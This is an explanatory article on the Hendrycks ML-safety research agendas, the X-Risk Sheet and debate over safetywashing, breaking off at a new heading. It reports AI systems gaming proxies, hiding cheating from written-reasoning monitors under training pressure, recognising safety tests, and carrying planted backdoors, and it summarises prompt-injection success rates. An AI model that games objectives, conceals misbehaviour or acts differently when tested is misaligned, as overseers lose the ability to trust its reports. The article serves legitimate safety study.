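# "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research": the research agendas behind the Center for AI Safety

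## Choosing a safety problem: the 2021 agenda and its four areas

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train a system on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. ML safety is research into how to keep such systems from doing harm. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed a programme for this research in two papers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) lists technical problems that they thought were ready for researchers to take up. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, June 2022) is a guide to judging whether a project lowers existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit whose research programme builds on both papers.

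Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the first paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had already helped to write an earlier list of safety problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two start with a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for finishing fast may knock over a vase (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). In the third, the designer knows the right objective but cannot check it often, so the robot must guess whether a stray object is rubbish or somebody's phone (scalable oversight). The last two arise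 in learning. The robot may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting (safe exploration), or apply what it learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift, a gap between the conditions of training and those of use).

Five years later, Hendrycks and three coauthors kept robustness and parts of alignment from that list and widened the rest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long 2024 study, finds the newer agenda broader in its coverage of monitoring and systemic effects. The agenda also gives far more weight to deliberate attackers than the earlier paper, which was about accidents. Hendrycks and his coauthors looked for problems where they expected greater capabilities to make systems less safe, or that they expected to get harder during the 2020s for other reasons.

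### An agenda for people who did not worry about extinction

The 2021 paper barely hints at existential risk, and this was deliberate. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, co-written by Hendrycks, explains that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion. He had given more detail in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021), part of a regular digest of alignment research. The paper avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability in every area) and uses "permanent catastrophe" where it has to refer to the worst outcomes.

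Hendrycks wanted over a third of ML researchers to work on safety. He thought the problems needed thousands of people, and that an agenda about AGI alone would never recruit them. He believed safety comes from many small improvements that accumulate quickly, and that a handful of people with the right motives could not produce enough of them. He also expected that researchers who had not learned to deal with existing risks would be harder to recruit to work on unfamiliar ones. He planned to offer interesting problems, make them prestigious to work on, and leave the philosophical arguments aside.

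As a result, each problem has two justifications, for different readers. Academics read that anomaly detection helps the operators of dangerous machinery, while newsletter readers learned that it could help catch engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI systems. Rohin Shah, who runs the newsletter, did not assess the paper there. Hendrycks wrote both the summary and the opinion, and Shah's praise in that issue was for a new newsletter on empirical safety research that Hendrycks had started. The issue is therefore good evidence of what the authors intended, but no evidence of how other alignment researchers rated the paper.

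### Three reasons to start early

The first reason given in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is that late safety work achieves little. The paper cites a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense, in which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller put about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. Another example is the Internet, which began as an academic tool with no thought of security and which engineers have been patching for decades. The third is Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw. It supports a separate point, that expert checking is no substitute for the test of time. These are all analogies, and the 75% may not carry over to AI, because an aircraft is hard to redesign once built, whereas developers retrain AI models repeatedly and add safeguards afterwards.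 The paper gives no equivalent figure for AI.

The argument about software is stronger, because most of it describes ML systems directly. People write the instructions in an ordinary program, and others can read them, divide them into modules and fix a faulty line. A trained network consists of numerical weights set by an optimisation procedure. Its developers test it case by case, which leaves most possible inputs unchecked, and they cannot isolate an error in one component because the network has no cleanly separated components. It may also gain new abilities as it grows. Only the last step of the argument is historical: engineers' methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, so we should expect software methods not to carry over to ML.

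The third reason is competition, and the main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its rivals and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" adds that strong regulation almost always comes after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can delay it further. In 2021 this argument, too, was an analogy. Some evidence from the AI industry has since appeared, though it concerns disclosure more than unsafe shortcuts. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' economic incentives are an obstacle to transparency.

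Even if all three reasons hold, a larger research community is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't end the race itself. It can make safety cheaper, which reduces the temptation to skip it, and regulators can demand more once solutions exist.

### Robustness

Robustness is the ability of a system to withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. The most concerning unusual events are tail risks, which are unlikely but have very large consequences. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to oddities in the market, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Everyday objects also have a long tail of rare variations. A self-driving car must recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. As of 2021, this problem remained unsolved despite petabytes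 of driving data.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for scoring and comparing models, to cover rare events. These would include drastic changes of conditions that cause large drops in accuracy, and simulated worlds in which a random shock has permanent effects. The paper also calls for work on "competent errors", where an agent skilfully carries out the wrong task, such as booking a flight to the wrong city.

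Research on attackers had, in their view, settled too comfortably on a single definition. In the usual set-up an attacker takes an input x, such as a photograph, and adds a change δ that makes the model misclassify it, subject to a limit on size:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

As p goes to infinity, this limit means that no single pixel may change by more than ε, so with a small ε a person sees the same picture. The definition is mathematically convenient but unrealistic for many attacks. A malware writer only has to get past the detector and has no reason to keep the program similar to a harmless one. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image. So Hendrycks and colleagues called for work on perceptible attacks, on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand, and on defences that compare several sensors or adapt while in use.

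Prompt injection, which became a standard attack on language models, fits this wider definition. The attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, and no ε limits what the text may contain. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that success rates had been falling as training methods improved. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate at about 50% for an attacker with ten attempts. These findings are compatible because, if attempts were independent, a success rate of under 7% on each would give the attacker a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Progress against single attempts can therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

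### Monitoring

Monitoring means detecting hazards (sources of danger with the potential to harm), misuse and hidden behaviour in AI systems. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" takes as its model the small class of organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers or air traffic control with few catastrophes. These organisations depend on warnings, which for AI systems would come from anomaly detection, the recognition of inputs or behaviour unlike anything in training. A useful detector has to catch most real anomalies and raise few false alarms, because operators who hear constant alarms stop reacting. Detectors in 2021 were poor, and those for large images could not reliably flag unfamiliar kinds of random noise. The paper calls for detectors that work in real settings such as intrusion detection and biosafety, and that help operators find the cause of an anomaly and judge whether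 it is dangerous or only a nuisance.

Operators also need to know when to overrule a model. That is easier if the model has good calibration, which means that its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. For every value p,

P(the event happens | the model gives it probability p) = p

so that rain falls on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Models in 2021 were often overconfident, and the harder task was calibration on data unlike the training data.

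An honest model outputs only what it believes to be true, so a model that repeats a misconception it has absorbed is honest but wrong. The later post by Hendrycks and his co-author distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which also requires accuracy, because work on accuracy would make systems more capable in general (the 2022 paper's concern about "capabilities externalities"). Researchers could start by looking for inconsistencies, since a model that contradicts itself cannot have asserted only what it believes. The post also criticizes the experiments of the time, in which researchers goaded models into lying in contrived situations and then studied those lies.

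The remaining problem is hidden functionality. Suppose a face-recognition system controls a building's door, and someone has trained it to admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. The system behaves correctly in every ordinary test because the testers don't know about the jewellery. This is a backdoor, and attackers can plant one by slipping doctored examples into public data that developers later collect for training. Help Net Security uses the example of adding a few hundred malicious documents to show that attacking takes fewer resources than defending. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for researchers to act as both attacker and auditor, implanting known flaws in models to test whether detectors catch them.

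Some hidden abilities emerge without anyone planting them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, acquired arithmetic as OpenAI enlarged it, although the company had not set out to teach it any. Hendrycks and colleagues asked large laboratories to scan new models for dangerous abilities and to find ways of removing them, but warned that an ability may only seem to have gone. They also foresaw behaviour that resists inspection, and cited digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever the experimenter's monitoring was running. Fattahi (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists among its findings that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. Recognising a test is less serious than deceiving the tester, but it still makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and any scan for dangerous abilities depends on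 that evidence.

### Alignment

In these papers, alignment means giving systems good objectives and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" acknowledges at the start that part of the difficulty is social, since the companies that set the objectives do not pursue only the public interest. It then divides the technical part according to what can go wrong with an objective.

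An objective may be hard to specify. A platform can count clicks and viewing time but can't measure wellbeing, so it optimises for clicks. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for research on "value learning", which would produce models that estimate what people find pleasant or fair and distinguish clear moral cases from contested ones. An objective may also be hard to optimise even when everyone agrees on it. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so a system that aims for long-term wellbeing must wait a long time to learn whether it succeeded. A system that breaks its task into sub-goals may also end up serving those instead of the original objective. To address these difficulties, the paper proposes test environments full of moral choices, where researchers could observe how agents trade off values and steer them away from wanton harm.

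Another problem is proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal but fails at the goal itself. An agent that learned to play a boat-racing game earned a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and it never finished the race. If the proxy is V = U + e, where U is what the designer wants and e is the error in measuring it, an agent that searches hard enough for a high V will find the places where e is large. The agent then resembles an attacker hunting for inputs that fool a classifier. For this reason, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treats robustness as part of the remedy and recommends that researchers attack a learned reward function before an agent does.

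Proxies can also go out of date when events raise moral questions that nobody had settled. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes "value clarification", which means building systems that reason about ethics at an expert level, perhaps starting with philosophy olympiad questions. This is the most speculative item on the list, and the later post notes the objections that ethics is too unsettled to hand to a machine and that nobody would trust moral progress from one. The last problem is harm that was neither the designer's goal nor the system's objective, as when platforms that maximised clicks left many users addicted. For this, the paper suggests agents that prefer actions they can reverse.

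Developers check for cheating by reading the reasoning that language models now often write out before they answer, and a recent result suggests that this check is open to proxy gaming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put training pressure on the written reasoning itself. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the model to mention cheating less. This is a single small run,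 but it fits the pattern the 2021 paper describes, because mentions of cheating were a proxy for cheating and the training reduced the mentions.

### Systemic safety

Systemic safety aims to reduce dangers in the setting around AI systems, since even a reliable system can be dangerous in bad surroundings. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives the example of Cold War nuclear arsenals, which worked as designed while misunderstanding between governments brought the world close to disaster several times. In October 2021 Hendrycks still called the area "External Safety" and gave cyberwarfare and global turbulence as examples. A later version of the paper introduced the new name. He described the area to the newsletter's readers as technical research for reducing governance risks. The paper acknowledges that policy work is integral to safe deployment and presents these projects as what ML researchers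 can contribute with their existing skills.

The first project is cyberdefence. ML systems run on ordinary computers, so an intruder who exploits ordinary software can take over a well-aligned model or steal it. AI might also make attacks cheaper and let people without special skills carry them out. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for ML that detects intruders, predicts the next phase of an attack, finds flaws in code and eventually repairs them. The second project is better judgement in a crisis. The paper proposes forecasting systems, which researchers could test on pivotal historical events using only data from before each event. It also proposes advisory systems that point out considerations a decision-maker has missed. It warns that leaders might rely too much on these tools, or take greater risks because of them.

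In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* said that very little research existed on deep learning for cybersecurity. By September 2026, Google was promoting its new model for cyber defence, along with coding and office work (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The announcement doesn't show whether defenders are gaining an advantage, and attackers have advanced too. Fattahi's summary says AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* quotes the same international report as judging fully autonomous attacks still limited, but that judgement dates from February 2026, more than half a year before Google's announcement. The article also notes that AI can help attackers identify vulnerabilities. This is a problem for the 2021 paper's advice to keep to "clearly defensive" techniques, because one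 of the techniques it suggests, finding flaws in code, also helps attackers if they find the flaws first.

### Why work on all four

Hendrycks and colleagues justify the breadth of the list with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and a hazard does harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. An AI system needs both well-aligned objectives and a secure computer, because the model could pursue the wrong goal or an attacker could take over the computer. Four layers that each missed one hazard in ten would together miss one in ten thousand if they failed independently.

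That figure holds only if the layers fail independently, and the authors call their model "highly simplified". The layers were not independent in Google's training run, where pressure meant to make a model behave better also made it harder to monitor. A model that can recognise tests could likewise use that one ability to get past several checks. Developers have still adopted the idea and now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth.

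The Swiss cheese argument is a reason for a research community to spread its effort across problems, but it doesn't help a single researcher choose one. The experts consulted for "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also disagreed about priorities. Some thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same ones were the most critical. The paper therefore includes most of their suggestions and rates every problem in an appendix. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that honest AI and proxy gaming are easier to work on than value clarification.

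## Judging how a project bears on risk: the 2022 paper and its X-Risk Sheet

A researcher who has picked a problem from the 2021 list still has to work out whether solving it would make an existential catastrophe less likely. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) offer a method for doing this, much of it borrowed from industries that already run dangerous systems. They discuss existential risk openly, which the 2021 paper avoided. They also acknowledge that many people think the probability is low, and cite single-digit percentage estimates for the next century.

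### Splitting a risk into factors

The analysis starts with one hazard and splits the risk it poses into factors:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and common the source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional". Its multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so it helps to organise an argument but can't be used to calculate a figure for risk.

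The four research areas address different factors. Alignment reduces the hazard, because a model with better objectives is less dangerous. Robustness reduces vulnerability. Monitoring reduces exposure, because operators who notice a hazard early can avoid it if somebody acts on the warning. Systemic safety can reduce all three.

The paper then extends the equation to account for recovery after an accident:

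Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

If people lose control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope may be zero. Existential catastrophes are also permanent by definition, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of them is "limitlessly great". This conveys why prevention matters, but it makes the equation useless for comparing existential risks. As ability to cope shrinks to zero, every existential risk becomes infinite, however unlikely the hazard. Even if a project halved vulnerability, the risk would still be infinite.

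An easy fix is to multiply by "the lack of ability to cope", which *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a set of notes covering the same equation, describes as increasing risk. This factor would range from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). It would equal 1 for every existential risk, so the other three factors would decide the ranking. A researcher comparing existential risks can therefore use the shorter equation.

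### Counting nines

Percentages are a poor guide to reliability when failures are rare, so the paper counts "nines" instead. A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. *Nines of Reliability*, part of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), compares two improvements of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much. The second improvement adds more because it halves the number of failures.

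People accept the remaining risk of most technologies once they are reliable enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such level exists for existential risks, since a single failure is final. They add that the returns from each further nine of reliability (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) don't diminish steeply. Their calculation assumes that catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year (a Poisson process), so the average wait for the first is 1/λ years. One more nine cuts λ to a tenth of its value, so civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. They call the Poisson assumption simplistic, but the textbook repeats the result for any "risk of ruin".

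The result holds only if the system is the sole source of risk. With two independent hazards, the rates add, and expected survival is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂). If each hazard has a rate of 1% a year, expected survival is about 50 years. Cutting one rate to 0.1% raises expected survival to about 91 years, cutting that rate to 0.01% raises it to about 99, and eliminating that hazard raises it to 100. Returns diminish steeply unless somebody also works on the other hazard. Cutting both rates to 0.1% gives 500 years, ten times the original figure. This supports spreading effort across hazards more than perfecting the defence against one.

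### Looking beyond the root cause

The risk equation suits projects that act on a known hazard. Much safety work is less direct, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to require every researcher to name the specific failure their work would prevent. Older methods of analysis encourage this requirement. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, engineers look for the root cause of each way a system might fail, then rank the failures by severity, probability and ease of detection.

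Root-cause methods tend to assume that a single chain of events leads from one cause to one accident. In complex systems, causes feed back on each other, and an accident may require several at once. An investigator who traces a crash to a faulty part may stop there and miss why the part was faulty. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the reasons included competition with rivals and pressure on inspectors.

The paper therefore gives credit for research that addresses any factor contributing to failures. One factor is safety culture, the attitudes towards safety among the people who build a system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom the paper quotes, considers it "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Another is the cost of safety features, because designers are more likely to include cheap ones. Other factors include safety teams' budgets, competition, regulation, and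 alarm fatigue, which makes operators ignore warnings. Better anomaly detection could help with several of these at once by reducing alarm fatigue and making inspections cheaper.

Counting indirect effects also makes it easier to justify work that achieves nothing. MathiasKB raised this worry in a comment on *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a LessWrong post about people who portray their projects as more helpful to alignment than they are. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to become an AI policy trainee in the European Parliament, with only a strained account of how the work would lead to safe AI. Most of the people MathiasKB spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar errors, and many pointed to benefits such as "field-building". MathiasKB advised being very sceptical of work whose direct effects look unpromising.

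TW123, a commenter who worked for Hendrycks, replied that indirect effects are often very large. Even if they are, a large effect can be hard to predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika list the factors without giving a way to estimate how much a project changes them, so the estimate depends heavily on the researcher's judgement.

### Eight hazards that do not exist yet

The paper describes eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that a project might address:

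- **Weaponisation:** states or individuals use AI to cause destruction. Stealing a powerful system could be as easy as copying a file.
- **Enfeeblement:** people delegate so much to machines that they lose the knowledge needed to govern themselves.
- **Eroded epistemics:** personalised disinformation and highly persuasive AI damage a society's ability to reason and decide.
- **Proxy misspecification:** developers give a system a flawed stand-in for human values, and the system pursues it to an extreme.
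- **Value lock-in:** a small group uses AI to make its own values permanent, for example through surveillance and censorship.
- **Emergent functionality:** a model acquires abilities or goals that its developers did not expect and may discover only after release.
- **Deception:** a system misleads people because this helps it reach its goals. The paper's comparison is with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to cut emissions only under test.
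- **Power-seeking:** a system acquires power because power is useful for almost any goal.

Some of these had become less speculative by 2026. For instance, models that can tell a safety test from real use have one of the abilities needed for Volkswagen-style deception.

The list covers what could go wrong more fully than why people would let it happen. A year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sorted catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI race dynamics, organisational risks and rogue AIs, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Research*. The 2022 paper had treated races and organisational failings mostly as contributing factors, but the new scheme makes them separate categories of risk.

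### Influencing systems that nobody has built

Researchers in 2022 could not experiment on the systems that worried them most. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that people often improve a distant future without knowing its details, as they do when they save for retirement, and suggest several strategies for doing so.

Researchers can improve the field's understanding and its safety culture, above all by creating benchmarks that turn vague worries into tasks others can work on. They can build safety in early, for the reasons the 2021 paper gave. They can also change the costs that future decision-makers will weigh, by making safety features cheaper and attacks more expensive. Even an imperfect defence helps, because an attacker who faces higher costs is less likely to try.

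Another strategy is to prepare for a crisis. The paper quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". By the time a crisis comes, anomaly detectors might be simple and reliable enough for governments to require them. These strategies all assume that today's methods will carry over, at least in part, to stronger systems. If they don't, benchmarks and cheap defences lose much of their value, although a better safety culture could survive the change.

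The remaining strategy is to choose problems by three criteria. Importance is the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would probably bring. The paper rates twelve problems with one to three dots on each:

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
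| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Trojans (backdoors) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 |
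| Systemic safety | ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | ML for improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve problems get the top mark for importance, so differences in the overall scores come mostly from neglectedness and tractability. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" rates transparency (understanding the inner workings of models) as important as honest AI, but considers the field crowded and progress hard. Multiplying the three scores gives transparency 3 and honest AI 18. Cyberdefence also gets 18, despite its lower importance, because the paper rates it as both neglected and tractable. Cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with people and with each other, gets only 9 because of its low tractability.

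These ratings are the authors' rough estimates from 2022, which they expected to change. The neglectedness scores will probably go out of date first. Cyberdefence got three dots, and by 2026 Google was advertising a model for it. The ratings also apply only to one additional researcher, because if everybody followed them, the neglected problems would soon be crowded.

### The X-Risk Sheet

The paper ends with the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-item questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Seven items need a written answer. The other eight are checkboxes, and any tick is a warning sign.

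Hendrycks and Mazeika include completed sheets for five papers. One is for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2018), which made adversarial training a common baseline. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for the most damaging small change δ to each input x during training, and the network learns from the altered input:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

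Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the size of the error. The completed sheet, with questions and answers shortened, looks like this:

| Item | Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | How does the work reduce existential risk? | It could make objectives harder for a powerful AI to exploit |
| 2. Direct effects | Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes does it reduce? | Proxy gaming and misspecification; AI aggressively carrying out wrong routines |
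| 3. Diffuse effects | Which contributing factors does it affect? | Defence in depth, safety costs, monitoring tools, safety culture |
| 4. What's at stake | In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? | An AI with power over human lives games its objective |
| 5. Result fragility | Do the findings rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on settings? | No tick |
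| 6. Problem difficulty | Is it implausible that any system could ever do this much better than humans? | **Tick** |
| 7. Human unreliability | Does it depend strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability? | No tick |
| 8. Competitive pressures | Does it trade off strongly against capabilities or economic value? | **Tick** |
| 9. Overview of balance | How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | It lowers ordinary accuracy and addresses a security problem |
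| 10. Red teaming | How might it speed up capabilities or existential risks? | This paper doesn't, but other adversarial training has improved language models |
| 11. General tasks | Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | No tick |
| 12. General goals | Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency? | No tick |
| 13. General aptitude | Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill? | No tick |
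| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? | No tick |
| 15. Other | What else needs clarifying? | The costs may fall with further research |

The purpose of some items is not obvious. Item 6 matters because human-level AI may solve the problem without the researcher's help if machines can never do much better than people at the task. Item 7 draws on the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat handcrafted ones. Items 11 to 14 are meant to detect capabilities externalities, which are increases in general capabilities as a side effect of safety research.

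The argument for adversarial training in item 1 uses the 2021 paper's analogy between an attacker and an AI that games a proxy. According to the sheet, limits on small changes to an image may be irrelevant to proxies, but the method should transfer if someone finds a suitable measure of distance.

According to the sheet, adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs and considerably more expensive to train, so most real-world image classifiers did not use it. The sheet gives no figure for the lost accuracy. It counts the loss against the method in item 8, because companies may reject a less accurate model, and in the method's favour in item 9, because the loss helps to show that the method favours safety over capabilities. A defence that nobody adopts can therefore score well on item 9 without reducing the risk.

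### Researchers as their own examiners

The obvious weakness is that researchers grade themselves, and two of the five examples cover papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write. One of these papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the players' actions. To run the experiments, the team made a popular software library generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. According to the sheet, this "contributes to general capabilities research", yet the box for item 12, which lists efficiency by name, is not ticked. The explanation given is that the change was minor and similar tools already existed. That may be fair, but a less scrupulous researcher could excuse almost anything in the same way.

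Hendrycks and Mazeika can be generous when they assess other people's work too. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about idealised agents in finite environments. Item 5 applies to findings that haven't been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models, so a strict examiner would tick it, but they left it blank.

Together, the five sheets have six ticks out of a possible 40, and only one is among the 20 boxes about capabilities. Every example is a paper that the authors believe reduces risk, so readers never see a failing sheet. There is also no rule for turning the answers into a decision. The instructions say only that no individual answer is decisive.

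The comments on Scholl's post contain an early argument about whether the sheet would work. Hendrycks recommended it as a way for researchers to "collect evidence that they're not just advancing capabilities". Another commenter, Bird Concept, compared it to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before an experiment, saying that most students did what they had planned anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline.

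Bird Concept's example was the sheet for a paper on forecasting, which Hendrycks had linked to. Bird Concept had worked on AI forecasting for about two years and stopped, believing that it didn't matter much for alignment. The sheet's argument was that better forecasts could help political leaders decide well in a turbulent world. Bird Concept wrote that, at that level of abstraction, researchers could claim that most AI papers help. Widespread use of such sheets might then increase safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helps.

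TW123 agreed that people would exploit the questionnaire, but thought they would exploit vague claims in blog posts and conversation even more. Authors who fill in a sheet commit to a specific account that they can't adjust for each audience, and critics can attack it point by point. The Jiminy Cricket sheet supports this, because anyone can dispute the empty box now that the faster software has been disclosed. Neither commenter had data on whether filling in a sheet changes what researchers do.

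The benefit TW123 described depends on someone checking the sheet's answers, which TW123 hoped funders and reviewers would do. TW123 preferred to require the sheet only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding, and was wary of including it at every conference. A scoring rule would make checking quicker but would also give researchers a proxy to game.

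## Testing whether a method improves safety more than general capabilities

Researchers use the X-Risk Sheet to report whether their work speeds up AI progress in general, and readers mostly have to trust their answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika also propose a way to measure this. By "general capabilities" they mean broadly useful abilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making sequences of decisions. Improving these abilities can help or harm safety. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause an accident through ignorance, but more useful to a criminal and harder to control if it has the wrong goal.

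Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety benchmark. Model B gets a higher score with no change in general capabilities, while model C gets the same score by becoming more capable overall. Model C's extra capability is a capabilities externality, and it may bring dangers that the benchmark doesn't cover. For instance, a model that learns more chemistry will give better advice about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but it will also be able to provide more information about poisons. Although B and C have the same safety score, only B has clearly reduced risk.

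Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how far safety has advanced relative to general capabilities. Other people will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should aim to make them safer than they would be by default.

### A test in two steps

Researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, then how it affects correlates of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or scores in Atari games. If safety improves more than would be expected from its usual relationship with general capabilities, the method has improved the balance between them. Cautious researchers can accept only methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

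The paper's example is anomaly detection in image classifiers. A detector gives each image a score for how unusual it looks, and researchers summarise its performance as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image:

AUROC = P(score of anomaly > score of normal image)

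Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a team could report progress in safety just by training a better classifier. But extending the trend line to 100% accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88%. If the trend stayed linear, which it might not, a classifier that labelled every ordinary image correctly would still confuse an ordinary image with an anomaly in about 12% of side-by-side comparisons. The same plot includes methods that improve detection without much gain in accuracy, so researchers can also improve detection beyond what accuracy alone would predict.

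The second step can detect improvements only in the capabilities that someone measures. For example, the Jiminy Cricket team made text generation faster, and efficiency is a general capability, but an accuracy score would not have shown the improvement.

### Truthfulness and user preferences

Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness, a popular safety goal, into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They recommend that researchers who want a clear gain in safety work on calibration and honesty, because work on accuracy makes models more capable in general.

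Hendrycks and Mazeika's view of preference learning is more contentious. Developers ask people to compare a model's outputs, then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model produce outputs that people prefer. Many researchers regard this as alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training a system to please them at summarising, answering questions and writing code can make it more capable in general. They would prefer researchers to model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They cite, among others, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model trained on human feedback. John Schulman, who wrote the 2021 agenda with Hendrycks, also co-wrote that paper.

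The paper acknowledges that the criticism depends on which preferences developers use. It applies much more to a preference for better code than to a preference for a model that refuses to help build a bomb.

### Stronger models and careful racers

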